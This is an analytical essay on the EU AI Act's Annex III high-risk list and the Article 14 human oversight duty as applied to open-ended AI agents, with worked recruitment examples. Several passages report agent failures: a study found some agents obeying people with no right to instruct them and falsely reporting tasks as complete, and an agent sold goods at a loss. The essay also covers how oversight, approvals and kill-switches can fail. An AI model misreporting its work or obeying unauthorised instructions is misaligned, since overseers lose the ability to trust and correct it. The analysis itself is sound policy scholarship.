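# The EU AI Act's high-risk list and open-ended delegation to AI agents: where the human oversight duty applies

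## The question and the parts of the AI Act it turns on

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in April 2021, and the final text, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came out in July 2024. Two years later the EU amended it with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus). The Act puts duties on those who make AI systems and on those who use them at work. How strict these duties are depends mostly on what a system is for.

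One of these duties is human oversight, which applies only to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the makers of these systems must design them so that people can follow what a system is doing and step in. Some high-risk systems are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety parts of such products. The rest are for uses on a closed list in Annex III of the Act.

Software that ranks job applicants is on the high-risk list in Annex III, so its maker will have to build it for human oversight under Article 14. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. An AI agent (software that works towards a goal through a series of its own actions) might set a firm's prices, pick its suppliers and plan its budget, but Annex III has no entry for a company's general pricing, purchasing or budgeting. The maker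 of that agent may therefore have no duty under Article 14, even though the agent makes more decisions than the ranking tool, over a wider field.

Agents of this kind are already in use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) begins with a 2025 trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for profit, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Claude found suppliers for the drinks people wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to staff who asked, and ended the month at a loss. Anthropic later tried again with better models and a second agent as "CEO". Results improved in its own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same set-up lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The sums were trivial and the models are now old, but stocking and pricing are ordinary business functions,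 and Annex III names neither.

The question is how much of the work that people hand to agents the oversight duty covers. The answer matters most for open-ended delegation, where someone gives an agent a goal or a whole area of work and lets it decide which tasks to carry out. Many such handovers could also add up to a loss of control. A firm or a government could hand pricing, purchasing, planning and drafting to AI one function at a time, each for a sensible reason, and end up unable to steer the whole. Some researchers call the society-wide version gradual disempowerment. Annex III classifies systems by individual use, so it has no entry for the combined effect of these handovers.

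### Four levels of risk and a separate track for models

People usually draw the Act as a pyramid with four levels. The top level covers practices that Article 5 bans. The Commission counts nine, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Omnibus added the ninth, AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and that ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

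Most of the Act's requirements apply to the next category, high-risk systems. They cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. As the European Commission explains on the page for its draft guidelines on classification, a system is high-risk by this route if it falls into one of the use cases listed under these areas, so being used in employment, for example, is not enough.

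The third level is the transparency duties under Article 50. Chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and makers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones, so the pyramid is slightly misleading. A chatbot that screens job candidates, for example, is on two levels at once.

All other AI systems fall into the lowest risk level. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service last updated in October 2026, labels this level "not regulated". The label is nearly accurate, but Article 4 still requires every provider and deployer to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Since the Omnibus, they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding.

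General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, are outside the pyramid. They are large models that can do a wide range of tasks and that developers build into many different products. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them; Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added one during the negotiations. The European Parliament explains that the Act regulates systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A model with the most advanced capabilities may count as posing "systemic risk", and its provider then has to assess and reduce that risk. A model's autonomy and tool use can count towards that classification. These duties apply to the model and do not include the human oversight duty in Article 14.

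The Act may regulate the model inside a pricing agent and require the agent to disclose that it is an AI when it talks to people, but the duty to design the agent for human oversight depends on Annex III.

### Makers, users and agents

The Act splits responsibility mainly between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as an employer does with hiring software. A firm that builds an agent in-house and uses it for its own purchasing is both, because the definitions, reproduced in AGORA's unofficial plain-text copy, *EU AI Act* (2024), treat supply "for own use" as putting a system into service. Someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes is not a deployer, and the Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security use.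 It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use the system's output inside the EU.

Article 3(1) defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The definition covers both a spam filter and an agent that can make purchases with a company credit card. Autonomy is part of the definition, but greater autonomy does not make a system high-risk.

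A model becomes part of an AI system when a developer adds other components, typically an interface through which people or programs can use it. A general-purpose AI system is built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. Most current agents are at least close to this description, and many come from the companies that trained their underlying models. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, a part of the Commission, has exclusive competence to supervise a system whose provider also made the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group as the model's maker, with exceptions for some sectors that have their own supervisors. An unrelated firm that only uses the agent stays under the supervision of its national authority.

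The Act does not define "AI agent". Gardhouse and colleagues use the term for systems that independently take actions in pursuit of complex goals over time, with external tools and only limited or intermittent human oversight. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an entry on the European Commission's help desk for the Act, describes an agent more loosely, as something that takes in input from its environment and acts on that input in ways that may affect the environment. According to the entry, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and, because it usually has an interface, will also be an AI system. Agents are therefore "not a separate category of AI", and the existing rules on systems and models apply to them.

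This answer places agents inside the Act, along with nearly everything else that contains a model, but leaves open which agents are high-risk. The Commission says only that the extra requirements will apply "if" an agent is in that class. It also calls its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage" and says that the AI Office will consider developing strategies for the risks of agents if need be.

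The amended Act names agentic AI in only one place, Annex XIV, which the Omnibus added. The annex lists codes that outside assessors use to declare which kinds of AI they are competent to check. Code AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies that have no code of their own, "including Agentic AI". The annex does not define the phrase, and the code does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

### A law built like product-safety law

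Lawmakers modelled the high-risk regime on the EU's existing product safety rules. A toy maker, for example, states what a toy is for and which age group it suits, checks it against the legal requirements, fixes the CE mark to it and sells it. Under the AI Act, the provider likewise starts by stating the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as shown in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. The system then goes through a conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that it meets the high-risk requirements. The provider keeps monitoring the system after the sale. A later change that the original assessment did not cover counts as a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

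An independent body rarely does this assessment for systems on the Annex III list; the maker of a hiring tool, for example, will do its own. Lawmakers note in the recitals to the Omnibus, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, that only biometric systems currently need a category in the codes for outside assessors.

The EU borrowed this model partly because Article 1 makes improving the internal market a purpose of the Act, alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and the EU normally uses product rules to give products access to every national market after one set of checks. Another reason is that a large share of high-risk AI is built into medical devices, lifts and toys that already go through such checks. The Act lets their manufacturers add the AI requirements to procedures they already run.

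The method needs a stated use to test a system against. An error rate is hard to define for "run the purchasing department" but meaningful for sorting CVs. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. A closed list of uses fits this definition, and it helps companies, which can look up in advance whether the heavy duties apply to them.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach is arguably appropriate for conventional and even generative AI, but they object to it for agents. They argue that it works if one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use, if the system's risks then stay fairly stable, and if responsibility divides cleanly among the people involved. They call these premises "brittle" for software that plans and adapts as it goes. Their argument is strongest on the first premise, because a provider can describe a general-purpose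 agent in a sentence and still not know whether a customer will have it reorder printer paper or shortlist job candidates. Much then depends on whether the provider's own description determines if the agent is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act itself leaves this unsettled. The Commission addressed the point in non-binding draft guidelines on 19 May 2026.

### The dates after the Omnibus

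Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU AI Omnibus postponed it. Lawmakers split the Omnibus off from a larger package of digital legislation and sped it through so that it would take effect before that date, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The main dates are now as follows.

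| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged; 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older generative systems |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

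In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lawmakers attribute the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to member states that were slow to set up their national authorities, so it had little to do with agents. The standards matter because a provider's system is presumed to comply if the provider follows them. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The law firm Cooley describes the 16 extra months for Annex III systems as time to finish the standards and for companies to build their compliance programmes around them. However, the new dates will not move if the standards are late again.

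Even in December 2027, the duties will not apply to every system on the list. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before the rules apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. This exemption applies to the type and model rather than to each copy, so a vendor that lawfully sold one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 may keep selling the same design afterwards with no new obligations. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

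## What Article 14 requires, and from whom

Article 14 sets design requirements that a high-risk system must meet when a customer receives it, while Article 26 governs how the customer then uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the article's five paragraphs in the version of 27 July 2026.

### The five paragraphs

Under the general standard in paragraph 1, providers must design and develop the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it for as long as it is in use. A stop switch would probably not make oversight effective if nobody could follow the system's behaviour. The paragraph does not specify how closely people must monitor the system.

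Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. This matters most where such risks remain after the provider has met the other high-risk requirements. The paragraph does not list financial loss or an organisation's loss of control over its own affairs. Even if Anthropic's vending-machine agent had counted as high-risk, the purpose of Article 14 would not have included preventing it from selling metal cubes at a loss.

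Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use, so a more autonomous high-risk system needs different or stronger oversight. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A maker of hiring software could add a screen that holds back every rejection until a recruiter confirms it. It could instead specify that a recruiter should check the rejections.

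Paragraph 4 is the most detailed. The provider must deliver the system in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
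- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 names a psychological tendency, automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, treat the provision as an attempt to de-bias human oversight by law. As worded, the attempt is mild, because the provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and people who know about a bias can still have it.

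Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where two checks would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

That is the only place where Article 14 itself requires a person to confirm an output before anyone acts on it. For everything else on the list, a provider can comply with a system that acts without this confirmation, as long as competent people can follow, overrule and stop it. Data protection law separately limits fully automated decisions about people.

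### What the deployer owes

The person who oversees the system works for the deployer. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. A junior clerk who is not allowed to overrule the software lacks that authority and does not qualify, however well trained. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also follow the instructions for use, use them to monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and people have a right to know when a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

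Gardhouse and colleagues consider these duties thin. They read the Act as requiring the provider to design for oversight and specify the measures, but not requiring the deployer to put those measures into practice beyond appointing a competent person and watching passively. The Act probably requires more of deployers than that. Article 26(1) obliges them to use the system according to its instructions, and Article 27 refers to oversight measures "according to the instructions for use", so the measures seem to belong in the instructions. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for "implementing" the provider's measures, which would be odd if implementation were optional. The more serious weakness is that the deployer's duty depends so much on the quality of the instructions, since a deployer whose instructions call for a "regular review" has to do little more than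 that.

Some deployers also owe a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, which they must complete before they first use the system. Public bodies owe it, as do private companies that provide public services, for every area of Annex III except critical infrastructure. Any company that uses high-risk AI for credit scoring, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, owes it too. The assessment has to cover:

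- the processes in which the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the harm they risk;
- how the deployer will carry out human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The Omnibus reduced the paperwork: under the amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, deployers can refer to an existing data protection assessment or copy in the relevant parts. The AI Office must supply a template, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announces a consultation on a draft.

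A private employer that buys CV-sorting software normally does not have to carry out such an assessment, even though the software is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues list other gaps of the same kind, including commercial biometrics and privately run critical infrastructure. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum standard for public-sector deployers, of whom member states can demand more, whereas the duties on providers are fully harmonised across the EU.

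### Whether people correct the machine

The abilities in paragraph 4 suit a system with clear boundaries, outputs that a person can review, and a chance to intervene before those outputs have consequences. A tool that ranks job applicants meets all of these conditions and ought to be among the easiest systems to oversee. The recruiter sees a score, compares it with the CV and decides.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, tested this case with working professionals in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany in February 2023 to act as job and loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained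 simple statistical models on the results to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among their inputs, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser degree. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model, and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how their chosen applicants had actually performed. The researchers told those with a model which kind they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

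The professionals followed the generic model's discriminatory advice as readily as the fair model's advice, even though they knew it was discriminatory and had full power to override it. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic model, the gender bias reversed to disadvantage women, and Italian applicants also did worse.

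Yet even when the model's overall grades for two applicants differed by two points, the professionals followed the grades only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either model every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This finding fits Article 14 poorly, because the article names only the bias towards relying too much. Although the professionals ignored much of the useful advice, some of the model's discrimination still influenced their choices.

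This result should be read with some caution because the stakes were only about five euros per person, and the generic models were more accurate (about 92% against 85% in the researchers' own checks), which gave professionals a financial reason to follow them. That incentive may make the experiment more realistic, though. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A European Commission summary (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough on its own to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

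Walter (2023), in a policy brief written while the Act was still under negotiation, cites similar but less detailed evidence from a 2022 online laboratory experiment by Biermann and colleagues, in which participants failed to spot and improve incorrect AI output. Walter recommended relying on human monitors only where someone has proven that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The final Act requires competent overseers and a system they can effectively oversee, but it does not require a trial to show that the two together catch mistakes.

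### An agent that takes 400 steps a day

Suppose a company replaces the ranking tool with a recruitment agent, and that the agent is high-risk because it filters applicants. The company tells it to fill the open posts. The agent writes the advertisements, reads applications, looks candidates up, answers their questions, books interviews and rejects candidates. If it takes 400 steps in an eight-hour day, it averages one every 72 seconds.

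At that pace, an overseer could not review each step properly and would struggle to know in advance what to look for. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that the same agent can take a different route each time it does the same task. They have seen some routes take a handful of steps and others take thousands. Testing the agent before release therefore shows only some of the things it may do, because there is no single fixed behaviour to verify.

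A sequence of actions can also cause harm. An agent that reads a customer database and then emails an outside address may have leaked the data, though neither action is wrong by itself. Other harms show up only after a week or more. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe a "secretary agent" that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, at dozens of items an hour. It has a good reason for declining each meeting, either because the slot is taken or because the topic is minor. Over the week, most of the refusals fall on students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader would never have agreed to that policy, and she would not have found it by looking at any one refusal.

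Gardhouse and colleagues make the legal version of this criticism, arguing that Article 14(4) rests on the naive assumption that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. They also doubt the usual emergency tools. A kill-switch works only if someone has foreseen the event that should trigger it, which is often impossible when an agent is in an unfamiliar situation. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but some actions leave no such state to return to. The firm that builds the agent may also know too little about the underlying model to help users interpret the agent's behaviour, because the Act does not require model providers to disclose enough.

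The point about reversal is hard to answer. Once the recruitment agent has rejected a good candidate who then takes another job, an overseer cannot undo it. The point about kill-switches is weaker against the Act's wording, because a person with a stop button does not have to define the emergency beforehand. They do have to notice it in time, which is difficult at 72 seconds a step.

Baum and colleagues object to making the agent ask permission before everything it does, because this turns its work back into a series of single decisions for a person to approve and removes the reason for having an agent. Kaptein and colleagues describe practical weaknesses in approval too. Large numbers of agents produce more requests than people can meaningfully review, and a reviewer given a lot of context and little time may just click yes. The breach may already have happened by the time the request arrives.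 An attacker can also lead an agent up to the approval point through steps that each look innocent.

Article 14 does not require step-by-step approval, so the objection applies more to a bad way of complying than to the article itself. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, accepts in a non-binding guide to Article 14 that intervening in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. It also describes looser forms of oversight, in which people monitor the system's operation, or decide when and how to use it and how much discretion to keep. The less oversight a person can exercise, AESIA adds, the more demanding the other checks must be. But the maker of a recruitment agent cannot tell from the words "commensurate" and "proportionate" in Article 14 how much oversight is enough. The technical standard that should settle this, prEN 18229-1, is among those that are late.

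### Limits set in advance

Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight", which moves much of the oversight to before and after the agent acts. Before the work starts, the person in charge writes a "normative agenda" setting out the purposes of the job, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand back to a human. For the recruitment agent, the limits might allow it to book interviews but not to reject anyone, and it might have to hand over whenever an applicant mentions a disability. The agent then works alone within those terms. Afterwards, the person reviews what it did across many actions, identifies unintended patterns, and revises the agenda for the next round.

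They argue that this is compatible with Article 14 and match it to the abilities in paragraph 4. Records that a person can compare with the agenda serve the duty to enable monitoring. Including reasons in the agenda helps the overseer interpret what the agent does. The power to revise the agenda, together with tripwires and forced handovers, serves the duties on overriding and stopping. Writing the agenda could fall to the deployer under Article 26, while the provider would have to build an agent that can accept one. They leave open whether a deployer who writes an agenda makes a "substantial modification" and so becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

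The argument from the text is plausible. Paragraph 3 ties the oversight measures to the level of autonomy, and paragraph 1 requires effective oversight during use but does not require anyone to watch continuously. However, no regulator or court has confirmed this reading for agents. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda and an inspection schedule can produce tidy records without real control. Their account also covers only a single human principal, and they say it would need further work to cover an institution. Most deployers under Article 26 are companies and public authorities, where one person may write the agenda, another read the logs and a third be responsible for the result.

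Agents also may not keep to an agenda. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, who attacked live agents to see how they failed and catalogued 11 kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who had no right to instruct them. Others reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed that it was not, so an inspector who relied on an agent's own report would have missed the failure. Baum and colleagues think present systems do not meet their conditions in any demanding sense. They conclude that if anticipatory oversight is necessary for high-risk agents, companies should delay deploying them until the conditions can be met. They do not claim that deploying one now would breach Article 14, because that depends on the risks and context of each case.

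Kaptein and colleagues would add a layer of software outside the agent that checks each proposed action against everything the agent has done so far and calls in a human only at selected points. That would catch the database read followed by the outside email, which ordinary access controls miss because they treat each permission separately. The proposal is a conceptual framework without experimental results, and two of its three authors list a company, Kyvvu, as an affiliation. It also still relies on a person's judgement. People may be better at finding patterns in a week of records than at choosing between two applicants, but the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not test that.

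### With and without the duty

A provider whose agent is not high-risk has no duty under Article 14 to include a stop function, a way of overruling the agent or a record that a person can interpret. Its customers have no duty under Article 26 to put a competent person in charge of the agent, suspend it when it looks dangerous or keep its logs. The other high-risk requirements do not apply either. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 separate requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and finds that only a minority directly address risks specific to AI, while most concern process and documentation. For an agent, though, the process and documentation requirements may matter most, since nobody can inspect a week of its work without records or correct it without the authority to do so.

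Even for high-risk agents, Article 14 would leave a lot uncovered. An overseer would have nothing to object to if an agent slowly took over a firm's purchasing without hurting anyone. The duty also applies to each system separately, so a company with ten high-risk agents and ten competent overseers could comply in full even if nobody there knew how much of the company the agents were running.

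## How a use comes to be high-risk

Article 6 determines whether a system carries these duties, and the provider must apply it. The most detailed guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which works through the list with practical examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (paragraph 6), but the law firm Freshfields predicts in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) that they will shape market practice and what supervisors expect.

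Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product under the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product has to undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Every other system goes through Article 6(2) to (4), which the Omnibus left unchanged. In practice the provider has four questions to answer:

1. Is it an AI system, as the Act defines one?
2. Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III?
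3. If so, does it meet one of the four conditions for an exemption in Article 6(3), known as the filter?
4. Does it profile people? If it does, the filter is not available.

A system that matches a listed use is high-risk by default, unless it meets a filter condition and does no profiling. The definition of an AI system, which applies first, excludes very little software. It would probably exclude a script that only sorts applications by date of arrival, because the script infers nothing from its input.

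### Matching a listed use

Annex III is an exhaustive list (paragraph 65), so a use that is not on it is not high-risk by this route, even if it closely resembles a listed use. The Commission can add uses through a delegated act, a measure that amends parts of a law under powers granted by that law.

The entries on the high-risk list are broad. Point 4(a) covers AI for the recruitment or selection of people, "in particular" for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission treats these tasks as examples (paragraph 250), so the entry also covers a tool that searches social media and CV databases for possible candidates. A platform's software for ranking self-employed service providers is covered too. The software only has to appreciably influence the decision about who gets the job, not make it (paragraph 254).

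Whether a use is listed depends more on its purpose than on the technology. An employment agency's software for matching jobseekers to vacancies is listed, but software that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies is not, even if it works in much the same way, because the jobseeker runs it outside the employer's process. Using AI to target an advertisement for a particular vacancy can also be a listed use, but an advertisement that praises a company's culture is not. The European Commission is concerned about recruitment because hiring is the main way into the labour market, so decisions at this stage can affect someone's livelihood and career, and because employers have more power and information than applicants do (paragraph 244).

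Whether a system matches the high-risk list depends only on whether its intended purpose includes a listed use, and a person's involvement does not change that purpose (paragraph 70). In one of the European Commission's examples, recruiters can review, override or add to a ranking tool's suggestions, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. Freshfields considers this one of the most significant clarifications in the draft, since a provider cannot avoid the heavier duties just by adding a human approval step.

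Greater autonomy likewise does not make an agent high-risk, because whether a system is on the list does not depend on whether a person is present.

Several entries apply only to systems that evaluate natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies or other legal entities. A tool that scores people's credit is high-risk, but one that scores companies from their balance sheets is not (paragraph 74). A tool that does both is high-risk. Small businesses are harder to classify. Sole traders and freelancers count as natural persons (paragraph 73), yet in one example the European Commission excludes a tool that scores the owner of an unincorporated business, if it uses only business data. In another, it excludes a credit check on a company's owner who is backing a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. That reasoning is a little strained, since the check still evaluates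 the owner as a person.

Other entries depend on who uses the system. The law enforcement entries cover public authorities and private firms that act on their behalf, so an authority cannot avoid the rules by outsourcing the work (paragraphs 79 to 81). But an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering acts on its own behalf, so its system is not high-risk under that heading.

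The provider has to classify the system before it goes on the market or into service, whether or not anyone has used it yet (paragraph 78). This works well for a ranking tool, but less well for a general-purpose agent whose customers choose its tasks later.

Beyond checking the filter's four conditions, the provider does not assess whether the system poses a significant risk, or any risk at all (paragraph 88). A ranking tool with an excellent record is therefore still high-risk, and a tool can keep its exemption even though some risk may remain.

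### The filter

The filter exempts systems from high-risk classification if they match a listed use but do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system has to meet only one of the filter's conditions to qualify. The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights (paragraph 88).

A system is exempt from high-risk classification if it performs a narrow procedural task, such as changing the format of data or sorting documents into fixed categories. Software that schedules interviews is exempt because it compares calendars, proposes times, sends reminders and accommodates requests such as one for a sign language interpreter, but plays no part in choosing candidates. Software that checks a lawyer's bar membership number against the official register is also exempt. It reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed"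 and leaves any problem to the firm's staff.

A tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and skills falls under this exemption. If the tool itself works out which qualifications the job needs, it is high-risk, because those requirements can strongly influence who gets the job.

A system can also qualify if it improves the result of a task that a person has already completed. It may refine that result but not materially change it (paragraphs 94 to 96). A tool that corrects the grammar in a recruiter's finished interview report should meet this condition. If it also suggested a different verdict on the candidate, it would be reviewing the work rather than just improving it, and the European Commission stresses that lawmakers deliberately chose "improve" over "review".

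The exemption for detecting patterns in past decisions allows software a larger role. An employer can use a tool to check anonymised CV scores, interview notes and hiring outcomes for bias or inconsistency. In principle, a person may change an earlier assessment because of the tool's findings, but only after a proper review that also considers what the original assessor took into account (paragraph 102). The tool may not derive its own criteria from old decisions and propose a new assessment (paragraph 101).

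A preparatory task comes before the assessment itself, and whether it qualifies depends on its role in the process and how close it is to the final human decision (paragraph 107). Converting application files into one format and sorting degrees into standard categories without giving them any weight both qualify (paragraph 253). Organising CVs in a database that recruiters can search is also exempt. The European Commission calls this task "narrow procedural" but cites the condition for preparatory work. The inconsistency probably matters little, since a task can meet both conditions (paragraph 104). A preparatory task can give the recruiter general background information but not a specific recommendation about a case (paragraph 108).

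Ranking candidates meets none of these conditions. A score or a "top five" is an evaluation of particular people, and recruiters use it to decide whom to see.

Even a tool that meets a condition loses the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour (paragraphs 110 and 111). Predicting how well people would do a job is profiling, so ranking software would normally lose the exemption for this reason too. So would a background check that turns an applicant's employment history, finances and online activity into a risk score. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

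The rule also protects people other than the applicants. In another of the European Commission's examples, a tool looks for departures from past hiring patterns and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. Because it profiles the recruiters, the filter cannot exempt it. Profiling alone, however, does not put a system on the list. A shop's agent that profiles customers to sell them shoes matches no listed use, so neither the filter nor its exception applies.

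Providers also cannot use the filter to exempt a high-risk system by splitting it into harmless-looking parts. If several components together materially influence a decision about an individual, they count as one system (paragraph 75), and the European Commission expressly extends this rule to agentic AI. The recruitment agent that takes 400 steps a day would be exempt if it only booked interviews, but it also rejects candidates, so the whole agent is high-risk.

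How far this goes is less clear. Paragraph 75 applies only where the linked actions together serve a listed purpose, and under paragraph 76 a genuinely separable procedural function can still be exempt. Paragraph 90, read literally, is much wider, because it rules out the exemption for any system that is part of an agentic one. But it also cites paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, so the drafting may be loose. Freshfields takes the narrower view that a component loses the exemption when the combined system materially influences an individual decision within a listed use. That reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since under the literal one an interview scheduler could become high-risk merely because its maker built it as part of an agent.

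### Who checks the provider's answer

The provider decides for itself whether the filter applies. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must document the system's intended purpose, the listed use it matches, the condition it meets and why it does no profiling (paragraph 115). An authority can ask for this document at any time, but the provider does not need the authority's approval. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, and the European Commission encourages customers to check the entry before they buy.

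The Omnibus kept both duties but deleted points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B, so providers have less information to register. In its recitals, the European Union still describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

Authorities can overrule the provider under Article 80. A market surveillance authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the provider wrongly relied on the filter (activeMind.legal, *Article 80*). If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it must require the provider to bring the system into compliance without undue delay. A provider that fails to do so faces fines and provisional measures (European Commission, *Article 80*). The authority can also penalise a provider that misclassified a system to get round the rules (paragraph 117). The AI Office has the same powers over the systems it supervises.

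Under Article 80, the authority bases its evaluation on the filter's conditions "and the Commission guidelines". The final guidelines will therefore carry weight even though they are non-binding. A provider that departs from them can still argue its case in court, but the authority will probably start from the Commission's reading.

A provider creates this paper trail only when it accepts that its system matches a listed use and then claims an exemption. A provider that finds no match has nothing to document under Article 6(4) and nothing to register. Authorities supervise that judgement too (paragraph 13), but they have no database entry or written assessment to start from. The maker of a pricing agent would normally find no match.

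### Arguments over a list of uses

The main argument for a closed list is proportionality. Only a limited set of uses carries the heavy duties, and the European Commission says that this spares the majority of AI systems even within the eight areas (paragraph 65). It gives no figure, but the recruitment examples make the claim plausible, because many hiring tools, such as those that answer new employees' questions or flag discriminatory wording in advertisements, do not choose candidates. A list also gives companies legal certainty and spares them from estimating how much harm a product might do, and the classification has the same effect in every member state (paragraph 67).

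Estimating harm would be difficult, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, explain. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it does not define "combination". The most obvious method is to multiply the two for each possible event and add up the results:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Expected risk is the probability of each possible event, P(E), multiplied by the severity of its harm, s(E), and added up across events. If there is a 30% chance of a harm with a severity of 1,000, and otherwise nothing happens, the expected risk is 300. But an extreme harm with a tiny probability can get a low score. Severity is also hard to measure when the harm is to privacy or democracy, for which money is a poor unit.

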